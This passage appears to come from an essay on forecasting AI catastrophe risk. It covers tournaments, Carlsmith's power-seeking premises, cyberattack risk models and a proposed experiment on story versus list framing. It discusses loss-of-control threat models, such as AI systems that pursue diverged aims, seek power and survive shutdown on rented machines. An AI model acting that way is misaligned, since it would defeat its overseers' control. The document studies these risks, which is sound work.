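Field also ran a small experiment on presentation. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the problem of alignment, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the experiment did not establish that any text had an effect, and the vivid scenario did not stand out. Only 87 people reached the questions that followed, about 22 per text, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect. The texts also made different arguments, so a difference in their effects could not have been attributed to presentation alone.

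Some written answers hint that some experts discount AI risk scenarios that resemble science fiction. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another dismissed the assigned reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Both may have had other reasons for doubt, and two comments can't show how common the reaction is.

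### Forecasts that have come due

The tournament's resolved questions might show whether people discount outcomes that seem strange to them. The best-known result is AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters' median date for it was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also records AI scores well above what participants expected on three other tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

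The gold medal involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. With a less favourable set of problems, AI might have missed gold that year. It would still have won gold by July 2026, when several systems earned perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forum post that checks earlier predictions against events.

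AI has also moved beyond competition problems. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open research questions in 2026, and that formal proof checkers verified them.

Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on all four of the tournament's questions, but they were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Large-scale carbon capture was at least as unfamiliar as a machine that wins mathematics medals, so if forecasters generally discounted whatever is unfamiliar, their forecasts for both would have been too low.

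A simpler explanation is that people misjudged particular trends. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. Underestimation also persists where the subject is familiar. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert takes. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, testers had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

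The people most worried about AI have made reasonable short-term forecasts of its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, from human-level AI. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was too low. These results are evidence against the idea that people who give high estimates of risk generally overestimate AI. But the forecasts covered only a year, and they were about what AI can do, not whether people can control it.

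### The gap in 2026

By 2026 the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts on AI's likely impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among those who expected AI to match top professionals at nearly all non-physical work this century, the median date for this was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

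Superforecasters don't seem to dismiss harm from AI either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June that asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists mostly expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The public's lower estimate suggests that films about AI haven't made people credulous about every kind of AI disaster. But films rarely show a faulty power grid, so the result is little evidence of whether they make people overestimate the risk of an AI uprising.

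The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The odds are about 5.4 times as high in the rapid case. These estimates assume a rate of progress, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figures. They do show that experts' views on the first claim in the running example affect their estimates of the overall risk. Someone who underestimates progress may therefore underestimate the risk, even if they aren't influenced by how the scenario sounds.

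### Are the numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any of these figures. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

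They think a good track record would not settle whom to believe, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the truth and the other never goes below 1%. A common rule scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The second forecaster errs only on the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%, and scores about 0.01 worse on those on average, so the overall difference is roughly 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. After N forecasts, chance variation in the difference is about √(0.1/N). It would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for that variation to fall well below 0.0001.

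The figure is so large partly because nearly all the events in the example are ordinary and each forecaster gets a different set. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. This is a reason to test forecasters specifically on rare events. But such a test can't be used to check estimates of AI catastrophe, because nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble it.

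Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and then work among others who keep repeating that belief. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to err upwards. They acknowledge reasons for underestimation but set them aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. However, who bears the burden of proof can't show in which direction the estimates are biased. At least on the questions about AI progress that have resolved, forecasters erred on the low side.

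A reader who replied to the essay accepts that the risk is uncertain, but argues that if nobody can estimate it, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions are unnecessary. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

Their objection is strongest against a number given without reasons, such as a median on its own. They ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. Probabilities can also help locate a disagreement when nobody knows which side is right. Rosenberg and colleagues needed numbers to discover that the sceptics thought powerful AI this century was about as likely as their opponents did.

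## Breaking an argument into steps before asking for probabilities

Two forecasters who disagree about an AI catastrophe can often find out why by giving a probability for each step of the argument as well as for its conclusion. Separate steps also reduce a story's influence on the answer, because details such as a character's name or a silent server hall don't help anyone estimate how often safeguards would miss a flaw. But the method has errors of its own, and a badly divided argument can make almost any conclusion look unlikely.

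### From a story to a list of claims

To turn Ingrid's story into an argument, a forecaster first removes whatever could change without affecting the outcome: her name, the spring of 2038, the medicines and the nine countries. The 2040 deadline stays because it is part of the question. The rented machines aren't a necessary step, because a system could survive a shutdown order in other ways, but they are a reason to think that people might fail to regain control. The forecaster therefore lists them in the notes under the fourth claim instead of multiplying in a separate probability for them.

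The forecaster then marks which claims depend on which. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two diagrams that engineers use for this. A fault tree joins causes with AND if a failure needs all of them and with OR if any one is enough. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard can hold or fail.

Drawing the running example as an event tree shows a missing route to a loss of control. The safeguards might detect that the system's aims have diverged, and the company might keep using it anyway because a rival is close behind. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of continuing after such a warning, and people then have a 30% chance of being unable to regain control. The tree also needs a branch for causes that nobody has listed, because people tended to underestimate such causes in the fault-tree experiment with cars. Suppose these causes lead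 to a loss of control in 1% of the cases where somebody builds the system and neither listed route does.

| Route to losing control by 2040 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards miss the divergence | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 4.8% |
| The safeguards detect it, but the company carries on | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 1.4% |
| Any other cause | (0.8 − 0.062) × 0.01 | 0.7% |
| Total | | 7.0% (from unrounded figures) |

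The probabilities can be added because no two of these routes can happen together. With these invented numbers, a forecaster who considered only the route in the story would miss almost a third of the risk.

Some causes are hard to represent in an event tree. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that event trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. If a country slowly loses the ability to run its power grid without AI, there is no single moment when a safeguard fails. A forecaster can still give this process its own branch by asking about conditions at a given date, such as whether engineers could run the grid without AI in 2040.

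*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends estimating the parts of a complex scenario instead of the whole, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. This record can reveal a step whose only support is that it sounds familiar.

### How multiplication can mislead

If a forecaster gives each of five steps a probability of 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.33. If the correct probability for each step is 0.95, the correct answer is 0.77. Setting every step 15 percentage points too low therefore gives less than half the correct answer.

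One way to make this mistake is to forget that earlier steps are evidence about later ones. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to be careless or careful, and that five things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Each has a 95% chance of going wrong if the developers are careless and a 65% chance if they are careful. Taken alone, each has an 80% chance, which would again give 0.33. The correct total is higher:

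0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44

If four things have already gone wrong, the developers are probably careless, and the chance that the fifth will also go wrong is about 90%. A forecaster who gives the fifth step a probability of 80% hasn't imagined that the first four failures have already happened.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky blames this error for the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination, while Silver's figures implied 25%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had pictured the last two stages as they looked in 2015, rather than as they would look once Trump had passed the first four.

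Yudkowsky also says that people overlook other ways of reaching an outcome and avoid probabilities close to 1 because those sound overconfident. A sceptic can therefore make any event seem improbable by adding stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the same argument, finds that the sixth stage in Silver's list, a fight at the party's convention, was unnecessary. The fight never took place because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage.

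Yudkowsky advises against ever estimating a probability by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. One surprising nomination is not enough evidence for such a broad rule, and Arbital acknowledges that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. The multiplication is correct when every stage is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The dispute is over how well people can estimate those probabilities.

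Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), points out that the original post used conditional probabilities and that no alternative route to revival seemed at all likely. Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising steps succeed. An early version also included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Using a single branch for unlisted causes makes their total probability easier to control.

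Kaufman defends the method by pointing to businesses, which predict how many people will complete a process more accurately by estimating how many will get through each step than by guessing the overall rate. But nobody can count past losses of control over highly capable AI the way a business can count the people who drop out at each step.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* discusses the opposite error, which can occur when an argument lists many ways for something to happen. If ten independent routes to a catastrophe each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 18%. If a forecaster gives each route 5%, the estimate rises to 40%. Support theory predicts that people will give more probability to routes they consider separately, so adding routes to correct an underestimate can produce an overestimate.

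### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate AI risk in steps. It divides the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Twelve outside reviewers later gave their own estimates, most of them using the same premises. A group of superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment did the same, and Carlsmith describes their results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table includes two of the reviewers, Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and the philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimates were far apart.

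| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
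| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable and, by May 2022, had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. With optimistic and pessimistic values, the original calculation gave results from about 1% to 40%. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

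The steps show where people disagree. Multiplying the first three premises gives 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters thought it more likely that people would build such systems and struggle to make them safe. Multiplying the last three gives 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. As in the long debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organized, they disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

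Part of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from a moral judgment. Carlsmith regards the last premise, that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics. Without that premise, Carlsmith's estimate is 5.4% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%. Asking only for the probability of "existential catastrophe" would mix the forecast with the moral judgment.

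Wording may also affect the estimates. The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half their figure for the systems in the first premise. The definitions differ, so the answers can be consistent, but Carlsmith questions whether the definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

Soares, one of the twelve reviewers, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the number of premises may have determined the result. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will choose probabilities near one half, so their product will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had also got about 5% from a version with three premises, but this was a weak check because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent.

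Soares's own estimates gave a lower total when the argument had more steps. With three premises, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares's quick estimates for the six premises multiplied to 69%, even though Soares knew about this bias and was arguing against it.

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with six at 2% or less, so the format doesn't force everyone to the same answer, but it could still pull most answers down. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 21 percentage points higher than the product of his premise probabilities, and the superforecasters' was about five times the product of theirs. But Kokotajlo may have included catastrophes that the premises don't cover, and the superforecasters' six medians can come from different people, so their product need not match anybody's overall view. Good Judgment's survey avoided the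 problem with medians by also asking the superforecasters whether their direct estimate differed from the product of their own probabilities.

In reply to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A forecaster has to divide an argument where the real uncertainties are, and a cause that affects several steps should become its own premise. In Silver's case, that premise might have been that Trump was an unusually good campaigner. In the earlier example, it would be that developers are careless, and estimating the remaining steps separately for careless and careful developers gives the correct 0.44.

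### Giving the safe outcomes their own steps

Carlsmith also wrote an optimistic version of the argument, in which humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false. Soares objected that this only restates the same calculation and, like a concerned participant in the debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organized, wanted a list of what must go right for humanity to survive. In Soares's example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem, and researchers who take it seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give humanity only a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He suggests that asking how to avoid catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state in which it is very unlikely, leads to lower estimates of risk.

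Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, give the safe outcomes explicit routes. Humanity survives if one of four things happens:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

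Each route has its own difficulty. AI has been improving quickly, a ban would have to restrain every competitor, powerful systems may compete with humans for resources, and no method of detection is perfectly reliable. To avoid counting the same survival twice, Cappelen and colleagues estimate each route's chance of success assuming the earlier ones have failed. In their analogy, a castaway waiting for a boat from either of two companies needs to know how likely the second is to send one if the first does not.

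They argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. The required confidence is lower than that suggests. If each of the four has a 68% chance of working after the earlier ones fail, the chance that all four fail is 0.32⁴, or about 1%. But each probability has to be conditional on the earlier failures. A civilization that had failed to stop dangerous research and to give AI safe goals might also be bad at detecting dangerous systems, so the last probability could be well below 68%.

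Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach shifts the burden of proof to people who doubt the risk, who must then explain how things go well. But it keeps the structure Soares criticized, because survival still needs only one success. A forecaster can go further by listing what each safe outcome requires. In the running example, a highly capable system has a 50% chance of having the aims its makers intended. Suppose this requires that training works, that the aims survive later updates, and that every rival developer also succeeds. If the forecaster gives each requirement a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all three is 34%. Either the 50% was too high or some of the new figures are too low. Accepting the 34% would raise the first route in the table from 4.8% to 6.3%.

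### Experts estimate the steps of a cyberattack

Research groups have begun to ask experts for the probabilities of individual steps in AI threats. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI. Each model estimates the expected damage per year:

attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

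If AI increased each factor by only a fifth, the expected damage would roughly double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

The researchers further divided the probability of success into the steps of an attack, which they took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's shorter account of the project, says they included a step only if its failure would stop the attack. They left out steps whose success another part of the model already covered. These rules guard against unnecessary stages like the sixth one in Silver's list.

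For each of the nine models, the researchers first estimated the risk without AI. For one of them, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had AI of various abilities. A typical question was how likely a particular kind of attacker would be to complete a particular step against a particular target, given an AI that could solve hacking problems up to a stated difficulty. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements, and answered again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the same experts estimate every factor in a model because thinking about some factors helps them estimate the others.

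The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Their disagreement also grew as the AI's assumed ability increased. Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts and estimate AI's effect in all nine models. In seven of them, the AI available at the time raised the total above its level without AI. No single factor was responsible across the nine. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

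The models also assume that all factors are independent. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that a profitable attack would attract more attackers, while heavy losses would make defenders invest more. The team agreed, but said that modelling these connections would require more estimates that the experts might not make well.

The team hopes to repeat what happened in nuclear safety. In 1975, American regulators published WASH-1400, the first study to calculate the risk of reactor accidents systematically. It found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events instead of the catastrophic failures that regulators had worried about. Critics attacked the study, and the regulators partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with a minor event of this kind. The precedent is encouraging for anyone who fears that people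 overlook dull causes because of dramatic stories, although reactor engineers had far better data about their components than anyone has about future AI. The team is using a more qualitative approach for loss of control.

### Whether separate steps improve accuracy

The same commenter doubted that separate steps help at all, and thought experts would do better if asked directly for the total damage, because they could then consider everything relevant. The team replied that experts found narrow questions easier and that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from. They also cited a textbook that lists three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, as evidence that estimating the parts works better than estimating only the whole. They acknowledged that these studies are old and may not apply to their models, and they have not yet compared the two methods themselves.

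The commenter added that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, the disagreement must be about how the organizers combined the answers. This is a good reason to ask for both the narrow probabilities and the total. If the combined answers don't match the total, the forecaster knows to look for a route to the outcome that the steps left out, or a step whose probability was conditioned incorrectly on the earlier ones.

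Research on training forecasters provides some indirect evidence. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, trained some of its forecasters for less than an hour a year. Some learned to work through scenarios by examining assumptions, looking for the forces driving events, considering best and worst cases, and making sure that their probabilities totalled 100%. Others learned probabilistic reasoning, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events and recognize common biases. *Better forecasting*, a course chapter that summarizes the research, reports that both kinds of training improved accuracy by about 10%, as measured by the Brier score. This score squares the gap between a forecast and what happened, so a 10% improvement would reduce a score of 0.20 to 0.18.

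Each course taught several skills at once, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of dividing an argument into steps. It still suggests that thinking in scenarios need not make forecasts worse, perhaps because checking the total guards against the inflation seen in Tetlock's Canadian exercise. The tournament's questions were about political and economic events whose outcomes were known in time to score the forecasts, so the benefit may not extend to forecasts about AI in 2040.

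The project also adjusted its group forecasts away from 50%, for example from 70% to 85%. The reasoning was that each member had only part of the available information, and that the group would be more confident if everyone had all of it. If an argument has five steps at 70% each, adjusting every step to 85% raises the probability that all five hold from 17% to 44%. But the project applied the adjustment to whole questions, so it would need testing before being used on the steps of an AI scenario.

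### Choosing steps that would change the estimate

A forecaster could divide an argument about AI in many ways, and many of the resulting questions wouldn't affect the conclusion much. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find questions that would. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would substantially change that estimate. They drew 75 forecasting questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen.

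The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate. A simplified calculation shows why the most shocking event isn't always the most informative. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. One event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 50%, while its absence would lower it to 4.5%. The average change is 0.9 percentage points. Another event has a 40% chance of happening and would raise the estimate only to 8%, but its absence would lower it to 3%. The average change is 2.4 points, so the less dramatic event is the better one to ask about.

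McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. This isn't surprising, since the websites don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction.

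The highest-scoring question was about AI causing many deaths and society responding badly. The next was much less like a film plot. Its answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. Experts valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, while superforecasters cared less about those and more about visible harm. This difference is only suggestive because there were so few participants.

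The method took a lot of work, and the eight superforecasters had to make some of their conditional forecasts very quickly. They may also be wrong about how the answers to the questions would change their estimates. The researchers can start checking this in 2030, when the first questions resolve.

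## Testing whether a forecast depends on how the case was told

Even when people divide an argument into steps, the way it was told may affect the probability they give each step. Someone who has just read about Ingrid may give 60% to the claim that the makers' safeguards miss the divergence, while someone who has read only the bare claim gives 40%. Neither can tell how much the telling affected their estimate, but a researcher can find out by varying the telling and keeping the argument the same. The procedure proposed below combines established methods with steps that researchers have apparently not tried on AI risk.

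### A proposed procedure

Participants say how likely people are to lose control of a highly capable AI system by 2040. They answer in three sessions, the second a week after the first and the third a month after that.

1. Before showing any text, record each participant's probability. Ask which films, books and reports about AI catastrophe they remember, and set a few factual questions about the arguments.
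2. Choose at random whether each participant reads the argument as a plain list of claims or as a story. Also choose at random whether they read it in both of the first two sessions, or only in the second after an unrelated text in the first.
3. The first time participants read the argument, stop them after each claim and ask how likely it is if the earlier claims are true.
4. Give every participant an account of how people keep control. Choose at random whether this is a list or a story, and make the story as vivid as the one about the threat.
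5. At the end of the second session, ask half the participants how likely people are to lose control, and the other half how likely they are not to.
6. On the next page, ask how familiar the text felt, how easy it was to follow and how vividly they pictured the events.
7. Ask for the two reasons that most affected their answer.
8. A month later, ask for the probability again without showing the text.

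Asking for a starting probability helps separate the text's effect from differences between people, but it can also hide that effect. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef and then invited them to revise their answers. Participants typically changed only 3 of 13 best estimates. Someone who wrote 5% a week ago might likewise repeat it to stay consistent. Researchers should therefore skip the starting question for a random part of the sample and check whether the text affects those people more. Hemming and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their own expertise were almost unrelated to their accuracy, which is a reason to measure expertise with factual questions instead.

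People who judge whether a claim is true when they first read it may be protected from the effect of repetition, as they are for trivia. But this judging could also remove the effect that the experiment is meant to measure, so a random half of the participants should instead rate how clearly each claim is written. If the story influences this half more than the other half, forecasters can reduce the bias simply by judging each claim when they first read it.

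The account of the safe outcome tests whether people respond specifically to the threat or to any story. In a safe version of Ingrid's story, she notices on the last evening of her review that the system has ordered supplies for an experiment nobody requested. She refuses to sign, and the company retrains the system. If a vivid story doubles the support for whatever it describes, support theory predicts that people who read both stories will give the same estimate as they would have after reading two lists.

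Participants should answer in numbers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance" of success. They meant about 30%, but Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something higher. Broad ranges also lose information. Rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate. All participants should use the same format, because switching between percentages and odds can itself change the answers. If one group estimates the probability of losing control and the other the probability of not losing it, and the two estimates total more than 100%, focusing on an outcome has probably inflated its estimate.

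Participants give their probability before answering the questions about familiarity and vividness, because those questions might prompt them to discount a vivid text. Their written reasons show what they took from the text. A coder who doesn't know which version a participant read can record whether each reason concerns one of the four claims, a new piece of information or a detail such as the silent server hall.

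Each random choice divides the whole sample in half, so a single experiment can use the same participants for every comparison. The researcher should publish the analysis plan before recruiting anyone. Ye and colleagues reviewed 182 studies of repetition and judged that 139 raised some concern about bias, mostly because the experimenters had not registered their plans in advance.

### Making the versions match

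When readers are randomly assigned to texts, any difference in their answers beyond chance is due to the difference between the texts. But a list and a story differ in many ways. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that people who learn one fact about a situation often change their beliefs about other aspects of it. Calling a country "a democracy", for example, changes where people think it is. A reader who learns that Ingrid spent three weeks on the test results might conclude that AI companies test their systems carefully, and so give a lower probability.

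Blind readers can check the match before the experiment starts. Suppose that ten people read only the list and ten read only the story, and none of them knows that another version exists. Each writes down every claim about how people could lose control and every reason for or against it, leaving out names and places. Another person, who doesn't know which text each summary came from, counts how many readers found each claim. The results might look like this:

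| Claim extracted | List readers | Story readers |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards miss the divergence | 10 | 9 |
| The system keeps running on rented machines | 1 | 8 |
| Companies test such systems carefully | 0 | 6 |

With these invented numbers, only the claim about safeguards matches. The researcher should add the rented machines and the three-week review to the list, then repeat the check with new readers. The researcher should treat counterarguments the same way. Another group can answer background questions, such as how many companies could build such a system, and their answers should not depend on which version they read.

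Language models could compare many drafts cheaply, but they are a poor substitute for human participants. *Scalable Delphi*, a 2026 paper on using models in place of expert panels, cites research in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. The paper examines how to evaluate such panels and does not study how people respond to stories.

Reading time matters too. Ye and colleagues found an average repetition effect of 0.48 standard deviations when people saw each statement for more than five seconds, compared with 0.39 for shorter times and 0.34 when people set their own pace. The pattern weakened under some assumptions about missing data, but it is a reason to give both groups the same reading time. The researcher should also commission several stories from different writers. With only one story, an apparent effect of storytelling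 could come from that particular story or its writer.

### What the comparison measures

A simple model of the answers is:

log-odds(p) = argument + b × telling + person + error

Here p is the probability a participant gives for losing control. "Argument" is the average log-odds participants give when the claims are presented as a plain list. "Telling" is 0 for the list and 1 for the story, so b is the presentation effect. "Person" is how far someone's answers usually lie above or below the average, and "error" covers everything else. Separating "person" from "error" requires more than one answer from each participant, which is another reason to ask for a starting probability. The other random choices add similar terms.

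Suppose the average log-odds correspond to 5% in the list group and 10% in the story group. Then b is about 0.75. If the story raises everyone's log-odds by b, a person who would have said 1% says 2.1%, and a person who would have said 50% says 68%.

The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the researcher has to replace answers of 0% with a small number, and the choice of number can affect the result. If 10% of the list group and 5% of the story group answer 0%, using 0.01% instead of 0.1% raises b by about 0.12. The researcher should therefore specify the replacement value in advance in the analysis plan, and also report the results with other replacement values.

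An average can also hide large differences between people. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, pooled individual answers from 59 studies of repetition. Where participants answered "true" or "false", repetition added 0.63 on average to the log-odds of answering "true", with a standard deviation of 0.67 between people. If susceptibility follows a bell curve, about 17% of people became less inclined to accept a statement when they saw it again. These log-odds describe the chance of answering "true", so they can't predict b. But the variation between people suggests that the model should allow b to differ from person to person.

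A b of 0.75 would show that the estimate depends on how the case was told, but not whether 5% or 10% is closer to the truth. Someone reading the list may skim the claim that people cannot regain control and not consider how a system could survive a shutdown order. The story describes how one could. If the argument is sound, people who read the story may have understood it better, and their higher estimate may be more accurate.

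A researcher can investigate this by giving readers a short comprehension test after the reading. If story readers do better, the researcher can add explanations to the list until new readers of both versions score equally well, and then repeat the experiment. If b falls to zero, the story probably worked by explaining the argument. If b stays at 0.75, better understanding is a less likely explanation, although the test may have missed a difference in understanding.

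A researcher could also test both versions on AI questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a company will withdraw a system because it failed a safety test. Scoring the answers would show which version produced more accurate forecasts. The result would be weaker evidence about forecasts for 2040, since stories may help people predict familiar kinds of events but mislead them about unprecedented ones.

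### Weakening the argument on purpose

People who follow an argument should change their estimate when the argument gets weaker. The experiment can test this with a second pair of texts, in which three independent teams examine the system and any of them can block its release. In the story, Ingrid would need the signatures of two outside testers. A reader who lowers the probability of the third claim from 0.4 to 0.1 for this reason should lower the total from 4.8% to 1.2%.

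The table shows four possible sets of results, with the strong list rounded to 5%.

| How readers respond to the extra safeguards | Strong list | Weakened list | Strong story | Weakened story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups lower their estimates equally in log-odds | 5% | 1.2% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Story readers mostly overlook them | 5% | 1.2% | 10% | 9% |
| Story readers respond more strongly | 5% | 1.2% | 10% | 1% |
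| Neither group responds | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

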